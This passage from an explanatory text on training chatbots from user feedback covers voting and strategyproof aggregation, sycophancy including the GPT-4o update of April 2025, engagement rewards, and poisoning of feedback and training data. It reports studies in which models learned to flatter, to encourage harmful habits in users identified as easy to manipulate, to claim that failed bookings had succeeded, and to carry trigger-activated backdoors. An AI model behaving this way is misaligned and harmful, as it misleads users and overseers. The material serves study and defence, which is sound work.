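Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the 51 who prefer A could pretend to prefer C to B. If all of them did so, A would keep its 102 points, B would fall from 149 to 98, and C would rise to 100. A would win, but C, which nobody ranks first, would finish only two points behind. At least 48 people would have to lie for this to work, so one person acting alone would gain nothing.

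With numerical ratings, a single person can shift the average by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a reply from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three rate honestly, the average is 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4, closer to their own opinion, by giving a 0. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way. Exaggerating does not help when the developer uses the median and each person only wants the result to be close to their honest rating.

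A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing ways of learning from raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, with labels added here, a rater called Ana cares only about detail and a rater called Ben only about warmth. One of two replies scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest and the system maximises their total reward, it chooses the balanced reply, which totals 1 rather than 0.75.

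Ana then rates replies as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail. By her ratings, the balanced reply is now worth 0 to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses the other reply. Ana's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad.

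Full protection can also greatly reduce the average reward. A classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. The other raters may all want the opposite of what that rater wants, or everyone may dislike both options. With k raters, the average reward can therefore be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or a tenth with ten raters. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

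Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection. Their method, the pessimistic median, estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters, one feature at a time. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With high probability, a rater who misreports gains at most

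C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant. κ is larger when the rater's comparisons leave out some things the system might do. Quadrupling n halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying.

The average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that depends on two terms, √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. This leaves aside logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possibilities. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. Volunteers are unlikely to do that, since most people who rated Cobot did so only a few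 times.

The guarantee also assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can change each feature without affecting the others. Ana and Ben's case doesn't meet the second condition, because the more detailed reply was also colder. The guarantee covers only one person misreporting alone, so a group that lies together could still move the median.

A median also ignores how strongly people feel, even when they report it honestly. In the Pell Grant example, the median user finds the information a slight nuisance, and this stays true however much it is worth to the other 20. Exaggerated need can't sway the result because the method doesn't take into account how great anyone's need is.

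### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. They give an example that shows how much depends on the choice. Among 23 voters, four rank three options A, B, C, another four rank them A, C, B, nine rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them C, B, A. Three established rules pick three different winners:

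| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives points for each place in the rankings | C |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes | A |
| Ranked pairs | Follows the head-to-head majorities, dropping the narrowest when they conflict | B |

The majorities conflict because they form a cycle. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

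In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule except one that simply follows a single person can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and order any two options only by how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers have to give up the last condition, which means a third option can affect the order of the other two. C's influence in the example with 51 and 49 people is therefore not a defect of the Borda count alone, though other rules can handle near-copies better.

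One proposal is to have a jury rank the same set of replies and combine the rankings by a published rule before training the reward model. Outsiders could then see and criticise the rule. But several people would have to judge each set of replies, and chatbot users mostly see only their own conversations. Another proposal is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, and then combine predictions for a representative sample of the population. This could correct for an audience that is mostly rich or mostly young. But some people's votes would then be a model's predictions, and the developer would have to collect personal information to make them.

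A system can also vary its answers. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix of replies would win a majority against them on average. For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Among methods that use only anonymous pairwise choices, maximal lotteries come close to the smallest possible worst-case loss in average reward. But they don't always protect minorities. In the example with 51 and 49 people, A wins every head-to-head contest, so the lottery always gives A. When the lottery does mix replies, two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which is acceptable if they want a poem but not if they are asking about a tax rule.

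Conitzer and colleagues also suggest choosing several replies that together represent the audience and presenting them as a list. This lets readers see that people disagree, but it makes answers longer and doesn't help a system that must take a single action, such as a robot choosing which way to turn.

The developer could instead train separate models for different groups. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant, so they split up and go to two. In the college example, a model for low-income students could mention the Pell Grant and another could leave it out. The developer would have to know or guess each student's group, and a wrong guess could lead a student to miss the grant. People within a group also disagree, so each model still needs an aggregation rule. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and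 might conflict with one another, and that a national government may need one system for everybody.

The extreme form of this approach gives each person their own version of the system. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a shared set of reward components and estimate from a handful of choices how much each user values each one. Nobody is outvoted, but such a system may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers want limits on personalization.

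## Systems that learn to please their audience

Developers use ratings, which show that someone approved of a reply, as a stand-in for whether the reply helped that person. Approval and benefit mostly go together, since people tend to like correct answers and working code. But even when every rating is sincere, people can overrate a reply, and training then rewards it as much as one that deserves the same rating.

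Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans. A candid reply pleases 60% of them and gives each person 10 points of benefit, while a flattering reply pleases 70% and gives each person 2. At first the chatbot is candid 90% of the time. If the reward is the share of people pleased, and β in the tuning formula is 0.1, each round of tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. If the developer tunes each version from the previous one, the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five. Over the five rounds, average benefit falls from 9.2 points to about 2.5, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would see an improvement every round, as approval rises from 61% to 69%.

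Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. People may also approve of a response that harms them if the harm appears only after they rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that people can't see everything a system does, so they may thank it for a booking it never made.

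### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined fresher data with changes to how the model used feedback and memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

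A small change in the weight of each signal can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply loses by 0.2 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar shift. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

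It is less clear how much user feedback was to blame. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But its second account said that each of the changes "may have played a part", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

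OpenAI did not claim that the thumbs signal alone caused the problem. Neither account describes training the same update without that signal, which would have shown how much it contributed. In the first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a routine part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it said this update added the signal. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way.

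Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they measured user approval, which training had already rewarded. People who give flattery a thumbs-up during training will probably do the same during a test.

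OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its expert testers, who try each model by hand, did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to the company. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

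OpenAI then changed its release procedure. It said it would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

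As one remedy, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction in training, which should help with advice that pleases people at first and disappoints them later. It would help less when people stay happy with the flattery.

### Sycophancy in eleven models

People seem to want more sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often eleven language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people.

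The clearest comparison uses 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher, by which they appear to mean percentage points.

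They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that explicitly took a side, the average endorsement rate was 47%. The median model took a side on 1,432 of the statements, so a typical model explicitly endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of all its replies. That is still troubling, but much less so than endorsement in 47% of all replies would be.

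The eleven models included GPT-4o and members of Meta's Llama 3 family, so the figures describe an earlier generation than the leading chatbots of late 2026, which could be more or less sycophantic. Sycophancy can change with a single update, as it did in April 2025, so a score for one version is a poor guide to the next. Cheng and colleagues propose repeating their measurements on models before release.

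They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those with the critical one, roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

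Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and those in the live chat were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain this effect.

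The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore show only the difference between endorsement and criticism, some of which may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. People who say they intend to apologise also may not do so.

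Even so, the study is good evidence that people will give higher ratings to replies that may be worse for them. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings, so they could not measure how much of today's sycophancy comes from such training. Some of it may come from the text models learn from before preference tuning, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much each contributes.

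### Training for engagement

A developer can also reward a system for keeping people interested, without asking for their opinion. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on what users did after each reply. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether they would keep the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and a third whether they would do both.

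The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the software displayed the one with the highest predicted reward. Irvine and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot itself, though they planned to do so later. They assigned each reward model to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
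|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error for the last column is about 4.5 points. According to the paper's abstract, conversation length increased by up to 70%, but the largest gain from a reward model in the detailed results is about 51%, in a separate test.

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest improvement in retention. Rewarding replies that users did not want to replace improved retention roughly twice as much, with little effect on length. The choice of signal therefore matters even for a company that cares only about engagement. Reply speed also had an effect, as conversations became 3% shorter when the team delayed each reply by one second.

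None of the measures shows whether people were better off. On an entertainment app, enjoyment is arguably the benefit, and someone who returns after a month may be having fun. But the figures would look the same if that person had become dependent on the chatbot and was neglecting their friends.

*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on AI-associated delusions, gives a more worrying example. It cites Moore and colleagues' finding that users tended to continue conversations in which a chatbot endorsed their delusions or attributed grand significance to them. This is a correlation, and people absorbed in a delusion may both talk more and draw more agreement. But a reward model trained on conversation length learns from correlations, so it could score such replies highly even if they don't prolong conversations.

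There is less evidence on how often this happens. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* separates harms that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from those they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred harms as hypotheses to test.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what training on approval could do to a model if some users rewarded harmful replies. They used KTO, the method for learning from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, to tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The software treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model, and repeated this with new conversations.

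In the first experiments, harmful behaviour could earn high ratings from every simulated user. Users in a therapy setting wanted support for habits such as drinking or gambling, and the model learned to encourage those habits. In a booking setting, where the tool always failed but the user could not see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

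Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. The team therefore made only a small share of the therapy users easy to manipulate, and gave the model notes about each user's character. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to the others.

A simple calculation shows why training favours such targeting. Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains 3 points of reward with a user who is easy to manipulate and loses 3 points with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected reward only if the user is more than 50% likely to be easy to manipulate. If 2% of users are easy to manipulate, encouraging everyone would lose reward on average. But if some cue is 100 times as common among these users as among others, a user who shows it has a 67% chance of being easy to manipulate (0.02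 × 100 / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98)). The policy with the highest expected reward therefore encourages only users who show the cue.

The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were easy to manipulate, the team replaced the notes about character with hints about favourite colours. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red and to behave properly with users who liked blue. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily manipulated users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

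This makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users receive harmful replies, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A standard set of test questions might not include the cue. When 2% of the users in training were easy to manipulate, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Benchmarks often showed no effect even when all the users had rewarded harmful replies.

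As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, in some runs making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably eliminate it. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions warned about hidden errors, but it still let many of these conversations through.

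Even a filter that removes every obvious case may not be enough. In the therapy setting, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly borderline, yet the model trained on them still learned to give clearly harmful replies. When asked to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a person who read that reasoning could still be misled.

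These experiments show what training can do if an audience contains people who reward harmful replies, but not how many such people exist, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Every conversation also received a score, whereas real users rate only a few, so learning to target 2% of a real audience would probably take far more conversations. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup were unrealistic, including the booking tool that never worked. They found similar behaviour in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to Llama.

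### Making the audience easier to please

A system can earn more approval by changing its audience as well as by adapting to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) divides such changes into two kinds. A system may change who uses it, for example by driving away people who are hard to please, or it may change what a particular person likes.

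A chatbot's approval rating can rise because users leave. Suppose 400 users enjoy flattery and 600 prefer candour. After the chatbot becomes more flattering, 90% of the first group and 40% of the second approve of it, so overall approval is 60%. If half of the second group then leaves and approval among the rest stays at 40%, overall approval rises to about 69%, although the chatbot has not improved and nobody has changed their mind. People who enjoy flattery will also provide a larger share of the ratings used in the next round of training.

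Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning method acts on. A news recommender that learns only from the next click may have no way to discover that outrage today makes readers more predictable next month, so the incentive to provoke outrage stays hidden. A change to the training procedure can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

The researchers demonstrated this with a simple prediction task. A program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. An ordinary learning method settled on zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own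 task easier scored better and were more likely to be copied, so guesses above 0.5 often became common.

A company could do something similar without intending to. Suppose it trains several versions of a chatbot on immediate ratings, releases each to different users, and after a month keeps the version with the best retention. Choosing by retention might reward a chatbot for changing its users, even though no single rating does.

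In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that recommenders trained with this population method changed users' interests earlier and more strongly. They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit later from changes it caused. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

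*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes dealing with unwanted changes in users' preferences before a recommender is released. The method models how preferences change, estimates the changes a new recommender would cause, and subtracts a penalty from its reward if those changes go beyond what the developer considers safe. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty caused changes much closer to those considered safe.

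Deciding which changes are safe is difficult. People's tastes change for good reasons too, such as when an argument persuades them or they discover a kind of music they had never heard. A system that preserved everyone's existing preferences would prevent these changes. No one can observe preferences directly, either. A developer can check whether the model predicts what people choose, but a good prediction doesn't show whether they would endorse how their choices have changed.

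Evidence that AI systems change people's judgement now comes from studies of people as well as simulations. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were more convinced that they were right after one conversation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* also cites a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot, in which repeated exchanges between people and AI systems amplified people's biases. In simulations, systems have learned to change people because doing so raised the systems' reward. Neither study shows this happening, and it would be hard to detect in a live product, where people's views change for many other reasons.

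### The case for user feedback

User feedback still has advantages. Williams and colleagues note that it costs the developer nothing and could let training continue without expensive labelling. It can also help a system suit different people, which a single group of annotators cannot do. Users know things that annotators don't, such as whether the advice fitted their situation. After the rollback, OpenAI said its thumbs signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o two days after completing the release.

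Complaints may be safer to learn from than praise, although users also complain about honest criticism. Chai also trained reward models on star ratings, and 84% of its users' ratings were the maximum of four stars. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars did so by 9.8%. Predicting four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than pursuing the best ratings. Conversation length is a doubtful measure of quality, but the result fits OpenAI's remark about thumbs-down.

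Using paid annotators would not remove the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them. Williams and colleagues cite a study of paid evaluators in which training on their judgements made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. But a model usually has no information about which annotator will judge a reply, so it can't learn to exploit that person's weaknesses. A developer who trains on users' ratings could get some of the same protection by hiding users' profiles and saved memories from the model. The protection would be incomplete, because people also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

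## Deliberate manipulation of training through user input

Even sincere ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter people. Some people also deliberately use ratings or other input to teach it behaviour that the developer doesn't want, which is known as feedback poisoning. They use the same buttons and text boxes as everyone else, so the developer can't tell from a single thumbs-up whether the user was sincere.

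People manipulate a system's training for different reasons. Vandals want to embarrass the developer, and almost any offensive output is enough. Someone else may want a chatbot to repeat a particular false claim, such as that the stock market has crashed. A company may want the chatbot to recommend the company's products. Protesters may want to make a system worse because they object to how its developer obtained the training data, or to the technology itself.

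An attacker's aim affects how easily a developer can notice the manipulation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse in general from attacks that change its behaviour in chosen cases. General damage should lower the model's scores on ordinary tests, but a false claim about one small company probably won't. A backdoor is even harder to find because it is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

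What a manipulator can achieve also depends on their access:

| Access | What the manipulator controls | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Their messages and their verdicts on the replies | The model writes the replies |
| Text | Whole examples, such as web pages or corrected answers | The developer decides which text to train on |
| Many accounts | How many people seem to agree | Each account takes time or money to create |

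### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to sound like a 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company intended it to learn from its conversations. Over the next 16 hours Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. Many were racist or sexist, and Microsoft took Tay offline. The company apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

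Many of Tay's offensive tweets required no learning. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, and people used this to make it post slurs and slogans. Repeating a sentence on request doesn't change how a system responds to the next user. Reporters could not establish whether Microsoft had built in this ability or Tay had learned it.

Other tweets are harder to explain. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay might have learned this from other users, from text Microsoft used before the launch, or from earlier messages in the same exchange. Only learning from other users would be a lasting effect of the audience. Asking the same question from new accounts before and after the abuse would have helped separate these explanations, but Tay was offline within a day.

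A Washington Post reporter noticed that Tay had sent several people almost identical tweets rejecting Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and suspected that Microsoft staff had begun to edit its output. The public record may therefore mix copied, learned and staff-written tweets. It shows that a hostile crowd can make a public chatbot offensive within hours, but provides little evidence of how much the crowd changed what Tay had learned.

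Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had held over 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. The audience may explain the difference, though the two systems and their platforms' rules also differed.

People still mistake a chatbot's repeating a claim for evidence that it learned the claim in training. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim less than 24 hours later. The title refers to training data, but this speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching the web when someone asked. If so, their weights had not changed, and deleting the page would probably have stopped them from repeating the claim.

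### Planting claims with ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how well a chatbot's training is protected from a user who can only rate its replies. Such a user can't put a sentence of their own into the training data as a reply, and other people's ratings should dilute theirs. The researchers wrote messages that led a model to make a false statement in some replies and a true one in others. They then simulated a user who rated the false replies up and the true ones down, mixed these ratings with ordinary ones, and tuned the model on all of them.

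The main experiments used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, the method for tuning on single thumbs. Of 2,000 rated items, 200 were poisoned. Some of the false claims described invented things, such as an animal called a wag, and others were fake financial headlines. In another version, the poisoned ratings favoured code that skipped a security check. The researchers then tested the tuned model with new questions, both multiple-choice and free-form:

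| What the ratings promoted | Choice of the poisoned option in multiple-choice tests | Poisoned free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented things | up to 65%, from 5% before tuning | Little change |
| Fake financial news | 81%, from 34% before tuning | Little change |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. In a less effective version of the attack involving invented things, the model picked the false option 51% of the time, so it had lost its strong preference for the correct answer but had not clearly come to prefer the false one. The 81% for financial news is better evidence that the model had come to favour the false answer, although it was already unreliable on such questions before the attack.

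Planting claims proved much harder with open questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots. For invented things and financial news, the model went back to its usual answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 items were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of free-form answers, but a real manipulator could hardly supply half of a popular chatbot's ratings.

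Insecure code was easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows is easier than replacing its knowledge with something new. The untuned model had presumably seen plenty of code that doesn't verify which server it is connecting to. Such code still runs, so a programmer may not notice the missing check.

The tuned models did about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who relied on that kind of test would have missed the change.

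The effect was much weaker under DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. The reported figures are 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in free-form answers, though it is unclear whether the 11% is a total or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but either reading is far below 65%.

The researchers did not tune a commercial chatbot either. They sent their messages to GPT-5, which made the false statement 43% of the time. This shows only that a commercial model will produce replies for a manipulator to rate. Whether the ratings would then change the model depends on which ratings its developer uses and what safeguards are in place.

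### Why the number can matter more than the share

In most of these experiments, poisoned items made up a tenth of the data or more. A large chatbot company can collect far more than 2,000 ratings, so 200 poisoned ones would be a much smaller share of its data. Hillel and colleagues also tested a smaller share, with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests.

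Ordinary ratings do little to correct a false claim unless they concern the same subject. Let m be the number of poisoned items, N the number of ordinary ones, and q the fraction of ordinary items that bear on the claim. Among the items that bear on it, the poisoned share is

m / (m + q × N).

Suppose a manipulator submits 200 ratings on a claim, and other users submit a million ratings in total. If none of the million are about that claim, the manipulator supplies all the relevant evidence, and collecting another million may not help. If one in 10,000 is relevant, there are 100 honest ratings on the claim, and the manipulator's share of the relevant ratings is 67%. If one in 100 is relevant, that share falls to 2%.

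This is a simplification, because a model also generalises from other subjects and doesn't just count ratings. But Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation: the poisoned items all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions. Their ordinary ratings came from a general public dataset, so they didn't test what happens when many honest users rate down the same false claim.

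The strongest evidence on how many malicious examples an attack needs comes from poisoned text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, as developers do, so the largest had over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They also included some documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

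For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A backdoor of this kind is close to the case where q is zero, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so the model doesn't learn from it how to respond to the trigger. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to refuse harmful requests except when the request included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned items with 100,000 items of ordinary data as with 1,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public service for customising models. In that experiment they supplied all the fine-tuning data themselves, so the result doesn't show that a user could do the same to the version of ChatGPT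 everyone uses.

Models needed more poisoned items to learn the behaviour when many arrived in the same batch of training data, perhaps because learning it takes several successive updates. In another experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters, more complex behaviours such as an agent that misbehaves only in certain situations, or poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned ratings matters too, but mainly in multiple-choice tests on small models.

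### Control over whole training examples

In most earlier research on poisoned feedback, the attacker had more access than an ordinary user. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human judgements used to train a reward model, to make a chatbot obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, measures how vulnerable models are to poisoned preference data, including when they are trained with DPO. According to Hillel and colleagues, attackers who poison preference data are typically assumed to control both the user's message and the model's reply. That assumption fits a dishonest contractor or someone tampering with a dataset better than a user clicking thumbs-up.

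Hillel and colleagues also put their own false replies directly into the training data, again as a tenth of 2,000 items. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93% of free-form answers. With ratings alone, the figures were at most 65% for invented things in multiple-choice tests and close to zero in free-form answers. Restricting users to ratings therefore gives considerable protection, at least against new false facts.

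Outsiders may gain greater access to training by offering developers data they want. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that raised a model's score on a benchmark, a standard public test, and also planted a backdoor. In one case, the data taught a model to label any text about AI as negative in tone. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario tested, and the backdoor worked at least 82% of the time.

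A developer who saw the higher score would have a reason to use the data. In some of the tests, another model rewrote the poisoned examples and software removed any that closely resembled the benchmark, yet the backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues used models of only 3 to 4 billion parameters and poisoned 2–10% of the examples, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large chatbot trained on data from many sources.

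### Fake accounts

A developer can weaken a manipulator by limiting each account's influence, but this encourages the manipulator to open more accounts. In a fake-account attack, also called a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many contributors. Suppose 570 users prefer short answers and 430 prefer long ones, and each account gets one vote. Someone who wants long answers needs 141 fake accounts to reverse the result. The difficulty of the attack depends on what it takes to open an account. An email address may take a minute to create, whereas 141 paid subscriptions would be expensive.

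Fake accounts also defeat rules that protect against a single dishonest rater. The pessimistic median, for example, limits what one rater can gain by lying, but the software counts a person with 20 accounts as 20 raters.

Spreading ratings across accounts can also make them harder to notice. A developer could easily spot one account that gives 200 thumbs-up to claims about the same imaginary animal, but 50 accounts giving four each may look like a minor fad. A high count doesn't prove bad faith, though. For example, Cobot's most active trainer apparently just liked roll calls.

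### Vote rigging on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by votes from an open audience. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry formula or something close to it. A high ranking is good publicity, so companies and their supporters have a reason to cheat.

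A small calculation shows how few votes a close race might take. Many leaderboards use a scale on which a model's lead over its opponents is

400 × log₁₀(wins / losses).

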